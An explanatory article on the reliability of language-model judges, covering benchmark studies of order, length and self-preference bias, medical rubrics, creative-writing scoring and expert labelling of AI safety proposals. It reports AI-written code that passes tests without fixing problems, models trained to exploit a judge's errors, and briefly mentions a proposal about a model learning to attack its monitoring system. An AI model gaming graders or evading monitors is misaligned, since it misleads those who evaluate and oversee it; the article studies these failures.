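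OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with a human rater 85% of the time on the first question of each pair, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Agreement also depended on how far apart the two models were in quality, rising from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. Many of the comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which could barely hold a conversation. Comparisons between today's leading models are more like those between the closest pairs.

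When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something the raters had missed, but people also accept persuasive explanations that are wrong.

### Order, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of order by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing each pair of very similar answers to the judges in both orders. They measured the effect of length by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserting a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information.

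| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 91% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 91% |

Swapping the order stops either model from benefiting from its position, but it also shrinks the measured difference between them. If 35% of verdicts depend only on the order, and one model wins 60% of the rest, its win rate is 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 50%, or 56.5%. By the sample-size formula, the evaluator needs more than twice as many comparisons to detect the difference as they would if no verdicts depended on the order. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%.

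Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that rates its own answers highly may be right. The usual method is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

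These judges are all obsolete, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, while varying the prompt and the rating scale. When the judges rated how positive or how toxic a sentence was, their average score over all the sentences was typically within 0.11 points of people's on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing the rating scale alone shifted a judge's scores by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale.

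The same judges also marked answers to 600 very hard exam questions. They were given the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the questions the researchers treated the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge set-ups as the truth, so an error that nearly all the judges made would count as correct.

Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistake. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. More detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 points, and switching to another model changed it by up to 56.1 points. Two studies with equally accurate judges could therefore report different pass rates for the same answers. Asking the judges to reason less, which saves money, changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

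### Several judges, or one judge several times

Running one judge repeatedly removes only the noise between runs, which is often small. On a scale from 1 to 10, Huang and colleagues measured noise of 0.095 between two runs of the same judge and 1.439 between different judges. A second judge from another company therefore adds far more information than a second run. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, varied models matched human judgments better than a single large judge did, showed less self-preference and cost less. A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, such as scoring long answers too highly.

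*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can repeat its own scores and still agree poorly with people. Two small judges each scored 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine people's. For the other, the figures were 92.3% and 0.340. Both judges date from 2024, so stronger ones would probably do better. The human raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, far above the 0.29 for EuroExec's experts. The answers came from a tiny model and may have varied so much in quality that they were easy to rate, but that would make the judges' low correlations with people more surprising.

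Clearer criteria help some judges. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric to make judges count things instead of weighing them up, the spread among strong judges' scores fell by 85%, but a weak judge's scores barely changed.

### HealthBench: applying doctors' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets each criterion.

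*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the criteria. An answer earns 7 points if it meets "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn. An answer that met a 7-point criterion, missed a 5-point one and made an 8-point mistake would score −1 out of 12.

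With this division of labour, physicians supply the medical knowledge once, when they write the criteria. Agnoli and colleagues, who had no clinical training, could therefore grade Google's AI-written search summaries on 41,180 criteria.

Several groups have compared a language model judge's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench answers. They report macro-F1, where 1 is a perfect score. It averages the judge's performance on criteria the answers met and criteria they didn't, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict.

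| Check | Judge | Judge against physicians | Physicians against one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues, 3,000 examples | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *MeditronFO* (2026), 29,511 judgements | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L* (2026), 412 judgements | Several | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |

In the two larger checks, the judge predicted a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician did. It did worse in the third, which covered only 52 conversations. A judge therefore seems about as good as a second physician at deciding whether an answer meets a written criterion, though physicians often disagree with each other about this.

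Scores from different judges are not comparable, though. OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 53.0% for its model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B gave the same model 59.9%, and another judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave it 69.3%. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct for this, because Gemma's scores were higher than GPT-4.1's on criteria specific to one question and lower on the broad criteria that many questions share.

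### What the criteria leave out

A rubric can reward only what its writers thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting one medical error into each of many answers to HealthBench questions. In one example, the error multiplied a dose by a hundred and the score barely changed. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers, and in about 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment.

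The sound answer and the altered one most often received the same score. With ties split evenly, HealthBench's rubrics favoured the sound answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two other judges also produced mostly ties, so a better judge would not solve the problem. The rubrics caught some predictable mistakes, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait, but usually missed wrong doses and thresholds.

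Farrow and colleagues then had a program look up each claim in answers where the rubric had missed the error. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were actually wrong, so a physician would still have to sort through the warnings.

OpenAI's later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations with clinicians and 1,135 criteria. It did even worse in the same test, with results close to chance, probably because it has about two criteria per conversation instead of eleven. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, found another weakness, which is that many of its criteria award full points for doing "at least one of the following". Splitting these into separate criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 points but didn't change the ranking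 of six models. The lower scores aren't necessarily better, because the physicians may have wanted to give full marks for doing one thing on the list.

Dixit and Hosseini also asked five models to find badly written criteria. The models mostly agreed about whether an answer met a criterion (chance-corrected agreement of 0.74 to 0.88) but hardly agreed about which criteria were flawed (0.08 to 0.30). This is a good reason to let models apply criteria and have people write and review them.

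OpenAI still pays people to compare answers. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote answers without AI, and a separate panel compared them with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 answers in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians'.

### GDPval: comparing professional work

Professional work is harder to reduce to a checklist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert 7 hours and produces a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although habits such as OpenAI models' frequent dashes may have given some away. The best model at the time, Claude Opus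 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

Each comparison took an expert over an hour, and each model needed nine comparisons per task, or roughly 2,000 hours in total. That would cost about $255,000 at the rate Mercor's clients pay. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore built a judge from GPT-5 to imitate the experts. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the judge beat chance by about three quarters as much as a second expert did.

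The judge fell further short of the experts' agreement with each other on work by OpenAI's own strongest models, which the researchers link to self-preference. Good work is also harder to tell from a professional's, which lowered agreement between experts too, but the judge's gap was smallest on other companies' models. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't handle them reliably, for example when the work required finding music online. They recommend expert comparison and don't consider the judge "a full substitute".

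### What it means to match a human rater

A judge can look better than it is if the evaluator compares it with an average. Suppose one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.559, as in the summary ratings above, and a judge correlates at 0.80 with the score that a very large panel would give. The formula behind the ceiling gives these expected correlations:

| | With one expert | With the average of ten experts |
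|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Another expert | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Comparing figures within a column shows that the judge has a small advantage over a person. The advantage looks much larger if the judge's 0.77 is compared with the 0.56 between two experts, because the 0.77 is measured against the experts' average. Averaging removed the experts' errors from the target, which makes it easier for anyone to predict.

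Calderon, Reichart and Dror's alternative annotator test compares a model fairly with human raters. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters, with an allowance because it is cheaper than a person. HealthBench's comparison of physicians with one another works similarly, and model judges passed it in the two larger checks.

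The percentages for GDPval and MT-Bench need a similar correction. If a share *p* of experts would choose the more popular of two answers, two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², while a judge that always makes the popular choice agrees with an expert with probability *p*. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on GDPval. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to a *p* of 82% if all the comparisons were equally hard. The maximum for a judge would then be 82%, and GDPval's judge would be about 16 points short of it instead of 5. (If the experts were unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest, the maximum would be 70.8%. The truth is probably somewhere between.)

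Even a judge that predicts the majority perfectly may be a poor rater. If only one physician in five notices a dangerous drug combination, a judge that misses it will agree with the majority and score better than that physician in every test described here. These tests show whether a judge rates like a typical member of the panel, which includes making the same mistakes.

The strongest recent claim for model judges comes from Huang and colleagues, who studied emotional-support conversations. They report that the combined scores of five judges reached a correlation of about 0.84, which measures how well the judges agreed with one another, and describe this as "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling", which they put at about 0.45. The judges' correlation with human ratings of a set of real conversations was about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied scores better. This was a weak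 test because most of the human ratings were near the top of the scale, but it gives no reason to think that the judges can replace people. Huang and colleagues argue that where people agree so little, a measure has to be validated in other ways. That may be right, but the judges could agree with one another because similar training gave them similar habits.

### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to need no judge, because a computer can run the code. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, a model has to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own automated tests.

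For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four experienced maintainers review 296 AI-written contributions to such projects, according to The Decoder. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Maintainers also reject some good work, so METR mixed in human-written code and adjusted for how often the reviewers rejected it.

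METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) suggests some of the reasons. AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. Their code often worked but had too few tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules or was hard to maintain. In the 2026 study, many contributions also failed to fix the underlying problem, although they passed the tests.

METR cautions that a human developer would normally get comments and a chance to revise, while the AI agents got neither. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share that maintainers would reject today may be lower. The studies still show that an automatic, repeatable check with no bias towards long answers can miss half of what maintainers care about. A test suite, like a physician's rubric, covers only the failures someone expected.

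### Training a model to please the judge

These gaps matter more when developers train a model on a judge's scores, as they also do with human approval. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge mistakenly favoured it, and training reinforces both kinds of answer.

A medical rubric can give a higher score to an answer with an error that its criteria don't cover. Suppose a careful answer makes four true claims and meets three criteria, while a longer one makes twelve claims, meets five criteria and includes a wrong dose that no criterion mentions. The longer answer scores higher, so a model trained on these scores learns to make more claims. Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less accurate.

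Style can also raise a judge's score. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations, and GPT-4's average score for the model's answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Much of that gain was real, because the original model had never learned to hold a conversation. But the model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Training on a much larger set of conversations raised the MMLU result to 47.1%, but GPT-4's score barely reflected this gain in knowledge, rising only to 6.00.

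Checking the judge before training offers limited protection. Even if people confirmed that it grades ordinary answers well, training produces answers that exploit its errors, and such answers were rare in the sample they checked. After training, a developer needs new human labels, or at least a different judge that was not used in training, though a judge with the same weaknesses would miss the same problems.

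### When a judge is adequate

A model judge is good enough when all of these conditions hold:

1. The judge has explicit criteria or a correct answer to work from. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included an answer it had worked out beforehand. This condition is hard to meet for fiction.
2. People have labelled a sample of the same kind of task, including answers from current models, and the judge agrees with them about as well as one of them agrees with the rest. With 200 labels, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.
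3. The evaluator wants to know which model is better, and the order stays the same with a second judge from another company. EuroExec's judge ranked six models correctly but misjudged how much of the checklist one of them met. A pass mark needs more checking than a ranking does.
4. Nobody has trained or selected the competing models using this judge or a close relative of it.
5. A rare, serious error wouldn't change the decision, or someone is looking for such errors separately.

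A company choosing between two prompts for a tool that summarises meetings could meet all five conditions in an afternoon or two. A company deciding whether a chatbot is safe to give advice about medicines would not meet the last condition unless clinicians also read the answers, because a judge with a good rubric can still give full marks to an answer that recommends a fatal dose.

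## Judging creative writing

A model judge cannot check a short story against a correct answer, and readers often disagree about what makes a story good. Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. Some relied on experts' overall impressions, while others split creativity into narrower questions. Researchers now use both approaches to judge stories that models write.

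### How people judge creativity

The consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982, relies on overall impressions. Experts, such as published poets for poems, rate every work independently. The researcher doesn't define creativity for them and asks them to compare the works with one another rather than with the greatest poems ever written. If the experts agree well enough, each work's score is the average of its ratings.

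The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of experts needed for a reliable average rating. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, the average of four experts has a reliability of 0.8. If they correlate at only about 0.3, as the EuroExec experts' rubric scores did, reaching that reliability takes ten experts. The experts must not confer, because the technique uses their agreement as evidence that they see the same thing in the work. They may also agree because they share a taste, and the technique can't separate the two causes.

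The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, from 1966, score a person's ideas for fluency (how many there are), flexibility (how varied), originality (how unusual) and elaboration (how detailed). *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) points out that fluency is less informative for language models, which can produce ideas in bulk.

In 2024 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests to finished stories. Three experts read each of 48 stories, judged it on 14 yes-or-no tests and explained their answers. Stories by successful professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by language models did, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). Chakrabarty and colleagues also had language models apply the tests, and none of the models' verdicts correlated positively with the experts'. Both results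 concern models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

### Two hundred stories and 115 volunteers

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with much newer models. They took 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others write a story from it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each wrote 20 more, using other premises from the forum. Volunteers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, and so did a model judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Neither was told which stories people had written.

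| Dimension | Volunteers: human stories | Volunteers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity (a personal voice) | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness (the story works) | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration (detail and depth) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency (it reads smoothly) | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility (varied perspectives) | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
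| Novelty (a fresh idea) | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality (few clichés) | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise (unexpected turns) | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness (it fits the request) | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value (rewarding to read) | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The volunteers' scores differed significantly on only two dimensions, authenticity and elaboration, and both differences favoured the AI stories. The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions and gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity.

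Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge has a strong bias towards AI writing, but the averages support a milder claim. The volunteers also scored the AI stories higher on every dimension except surprise, though most of the differences could be due to chance. For overall creativity, the volunteers scored the AI stories 0.11 points higher and the judge scored them 0.10 points higher. Only the judge's gap was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied while the volunteers' varied a lot. The judge's gap was larger than the volunteers' elsewhere, such as for novelty, where it was 0.70 points compared with 0.15.

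The researchers then checked whether the judge could at least rank the human stories as the volunteers did. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, the judge and the volunteers put about 66% of pairs of stories in the same order for elaboration, 62% for creativity and 50%, the rate expected by chance, for surprise.

The problem was partly that the judge scored too leniently. It gave the 100 human stories a combined total of about 490 out of 500 points for creativity, which left little room to rank them. Asking it to choose the better of two stories would have forced it to distinguish between them.

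The judge's creativity scores also seemed to measure something different from the volunteers'. The judge's correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and not at all with its scores for surprise. The volunteers' creativity scores correlated with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise and value.

Scores calculated directly from the text did no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text does not repeat phrases found on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the volunteers' creativity scores. Perplexity, which measures how hard each word is for a language model to predict rather than how surprising the plot is, tended to be slightly higher in stories that people liked less.

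### How far one judge and amateur stories carry the conclusion

The 115 volunteers ranged from professors to people with no link to universities, and 91% were native speakers of Italian. They could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who chose that version read an amateur's story in an AI's wording. This may have hidden some of the difference between the two sets of stories.

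Each story received about 2.2 ratings on average, which limits how closely any judge could match the volunteers' averages. If two volunteers agreed about as well as two EuroExec experts did on their rubric, with a correlation of 0.29, a perfect judge would correlate with those averages at about 0.69, or a tau of roughly 0.48. On that assumption, the judge reached about half the maximum for creativity. Noise could explain its 0.01 for surprise only if the volunteers barely agreed about which stories were surprising.

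The human stories that nearly tied with the AI stories were forum posts, and professional fiction might have scored far higher. Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's failure was observed in only one model, released in 2024. That model, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so it wasn't favouring its own work, though the AI stories may resemble what it would write. The judge's scores for usefulness mean little because its prompt included the story but not the premise the story was supposed to fit.

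The finding about surprise therefore looks more solid than the one about favouritism. Both need testing with stronger judges and more raters per story.

### Judges that did better

Lu and colleagues got the opposite result on favouritism. Their judge scored 150 plots by people and 150 by language models on setup, logic, development and originality. The human plots averaged 2.69 out of 5 and the AI plots 2.02. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about three quarters of the time.

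The human set included synopses from film websites, so the judge may have recognised some of them. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) found suggestive evidence that models score famous passages higher than unfamiliar imitations in the same style, although the originals were also better written. When Lu and colleagues' judge assessed the same item three times, its verdict stayed the same only 40% of the time, and small changes to the prompt could also alter it.

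LitBench, a 2025 test, is a closer match to the study of forum stories because the judge must pick which of two Reddit stories readers voted for. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose correctly 73% of the time, and models trained on tens of thousands of such votes reached 78%. Both are well above the 62% of pairs that Llama ordered correctly for creativity. The task was easier in one way, because a vote count is less noisy than two volunteers' scores. But forum votes measure popularity, and a popular story isn't necessarily creative.

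In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a judge on professional writers' edits, assuming that the edited version of a paragraph is usually better than the draft. They report that the judge picked the better text 74% of the time on a benchmark where general-purpose models barely beat chance, and that experienced writers preferred its selections 66% of the time. An edit shows fairly precisely what a professional objected to, which may be why this training helped, but it shows less about whether the story was worth writing.

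A judge could also learn one expert's taste at a time. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict each expert's verdicts on the 48 stories from the Torrance-based study. The predictions correlated with the verdicts at 0.52 to 0.61, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5 when it was given one example from the same expert.

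This comparison probably overstates how well the small models judge stories. They received an extra number measuring how much the expert's written explanation changed the model's assessment of the story, and an explanation such as "the ending is a cliché" nearly reveals the verdict. When the researchers trained the same models to predict the verdict and explanation from the story alone, chance-corrected agreement fell from about 0.4 to between 0.11 and 0.17. An evaluator with a new story has no expert explanation to provide, so the lower figures may better indicate how the models would perform in practice.

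### Two studies of the same Persian texts

*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) makes the clearest claim of close agreement. Two people and two models scored 200 short literary texts on themes such as love and despair. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which also falls when one rater is stricter or more lenient than the others.

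Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with the two human raters' average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.69, depending on the quality being scored and who wrote the text. The researchers call this agreement strong, but moderate would be more accurate. On the human texts, Claude agreed with the average about as well as the two raters agreed with each other, though an average is easier to match than one person's scores. GPT-4o did worse, giving higher scores to the AI texts and showing an agreement of −0.26 on the fluency of the human texts.

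Much of the same team then returned to texts from this dataset with five raters and seven judges. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, report these average correlations between the judges and the raters:

| Quality | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 |
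| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges did worst on the qualities readers probably care about most. Disagreement among the five raters may explain some of this. Worked examples, a vote among three models and a debate between models did not consistently improve the results.

These texts are also very short, often a single sentence. One reads, in translation, "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Being able to rate such a line does not show that a judge can assess pacing, character or endings.

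### Expert readers and everyone else

Groups of readers disagree about fiction, so a judge that matches "human preference" has to match a particular group. In a 2025 experiment, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked three AI models and writers with graduate training to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers for both style and quality, while other readers' preferences were mixed.

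The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages, overwhelmingly for faithfulness to the author's style and by a smaller margin for quality. Other readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI passages. The experts had apparently disliked the models' default style, which further training can remove. A judge validated on the experts' verdicts about prompted text could have learned to penalize that default style and little else, so it might have failed on the fine-tuned passages.

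The experiment says less about whole stories, because imitating 450 words of a known author doesn't require a plot or a new voice.

Ordinary readers may prefer AI writing because it is easier to read. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people often mistook AI poems for human work and preferred them to human poems because the AI poems were more straightforward. In the paper's own experiment, readers perceived models' texts as kitschy, which is consistent with the earlier study because many people enjoy kitsch.

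In a larger study that appeared in August 2026, researchers at Villanova University gave 1,682 readers three stories by people and AI versions of them, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (2026). CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) reports that readers found the AI stories more engaging but valued a story more if they believed a person had written it.

The number of readers makes the result precise for those stories, but three pairs are a small sample of fiction. If human and AI stories were equally good in general, one side or the other would still win all three a quarter of the time by chance. The AI also had the human stories to work from, so it may have kept their best ideas. The study only weakly supports the headline of Time's article, *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026).

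Evaluators should hide each text's authorship from both human and model judges. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) documents a bias towards supposedly human writing in both.

### Praise for nonsense

In August 2025 Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, noticed that GPT-5's fiction was full of striking images that made no sense. Language models nevertheless rated such prose highly. He suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 using other models' ratings, so it learned to write prose that model judges score well. That is possible, but Heilig inferred it from the prose and could not see how OpenAI had trained the model.

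Heilig later tested the judging separately, as The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. He repeated the tests many times.

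One of the most extreme nonsense versions of the text began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and it scored highly. The models consistently scored nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. The pattern held from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest version in March 2026. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

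Heilig varied one text step by step, so differences in plot or length are unlikely to explain the scores. The plain version is deliberately flat, so preferring a more vivid one would be reasonable. But the scores are damning because they stayed high even after the sentences stopped making sense.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at Cambridge who wasn't involved, doubts that people are so different. A literary hoax partly supports him. In 1944 an Australian magazine devoted an issue to the poems of Ern Malley, a fictional writer whose work two poets had assembled partly from random phrases. A fair comparison would also give Heilig's sentences to human readers, both experts and non-experts. Even if the sentences fooled some of them, a group would probably include a few who weren't fooled, whereas a developer who uses one judge for every story repeats that judge's mistakes.

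Retesting is difficult because the test phrases are now public. Heilig noticed GPT models describing some of them as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had trained the models to recognise them. A newer model might give his sentences low scores but still rate new nonsense highly, so each new test needs new sentences.

### Which parts of creative quality a judge can score

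Elaboration is the safest quality for a language model to judge. It had the highest correlation in the study of forum stories and one of the highest in the Persian one, probably because detail is visible on the page. Scoring it may not even require a language model. Modarres and colleagues found that simple measures of vocabulary and word patterns matched human ratings of elaboration, fluency and originality about as well as the best judge, and cost far less.

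Model judges' coherence scores for news summaries correlate moderately with experts' scores, which suggests that the models can judge coherence in plain prose to some extent. Heilig's tests cast doubt on whether they can do so in literary prose, where they may mistake confusion for depth. An evaluator could check this by including a few scrambled passages and seeing whether they score lower.

How well a judge can assess originality depends on how it is defined. The Persian judges did fairly well at saying whether a sentence avoided clichés. But a plot that seems fresh in one story can turn up again in the next fifty from the same model. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* cites a 2025 study in which models kept repeating plot elements across stories, while human plots rarely recurred. A person or a model can notice this only by reading many of a model's stories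 together, a task where a model judge's speed gives it an advantage over human readers.

There is no good evidence yet that a model judge can score surprise, emotional effect or voice, and asking it for reasons doesn't settle the matter. Moëll analysed models' reasoning as they rated prose and found that their stated reasons emphasised craft, depth and a distinctive voice, but their scores didn't always match those reasons.

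Newer models aren't clearly better at detecting subtle literary effects. *Claude and ChatGPT vs. a human annotator on "show, don't tell" features*, a post on a forum for AI developers, compares four models with one human reader on 100 scenes. The reader found the device "materialised metaphor" in 9 scenes. Grok found it in none, Gemini in about 2, ChatGPT 5.5 in 40 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. None agreed with the reader much more than chance would predict. The post's author suspects that the definition partly explains the disagreement, and a second human reader would help show whether it does.

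## Judging research proposals and cultural nuance

Experienced readers disagree about research proposals much as they do about short stories, and there is no answer key. But researchers can carry out a proposal and see whether it works. Evaluators have compared models' research judgement with both experts' opinions and actual results, and it matches the results much better.

### From ten researchers' opinions to 92 labels

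*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so the paper uses the opinions of people in the field as the standard.

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to each proposal, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus then wrote 80 new proposals per question. Model graders, with some human guidance, cut these to three per question, leaving 135 short proposals on 45 questions. One proposal is to study whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system learns enough from the system's side effects, such as delays, to attack it more successfully.

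Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Baig and colleagues turned the scores into labels in five steps:

1. Four researchers separately scored the three proposals for a question and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each member then revised their own scores.
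3. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.
4. The team kept a preference only if the researcher still had strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart.
5. It limited each proposal to ten comparisons, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 that remained.

In the third step, the comparison is with people who took no part in the conversation. This avoids a problem with the expert ratings of news summaries, where the experts saw one another's scores before the researchers measured their agreement.

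| Preferences included | Number | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least 2 points apart | 19 | 83% |
| Final set, including pairs from different questions | 92 | 77% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement across all preferences, which stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement on preferences held with "strong confidence" rose from 59% to 68%, perhaps because discussion showed people which opinions they still held after hearing an objection, so their confidence meant more afterwards. But there were so few of these preferences that the rise could be chance.

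Most of the final pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had different raters. For these pairs, the team drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% figure also depends on which comparisons the team removed to stay within the limit of ten, and other ways of choosing which to remove gave figures from 70% to 82%.

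Only 19 of the 353 preferences between proposals for the same question passed both filters. The 77% therefore applies only to pairs where one expert saw a large difference and felt sure of it. On an ordinary pair, one expert's opinion barely helped predict another's, so there was no standard for a model to meet.

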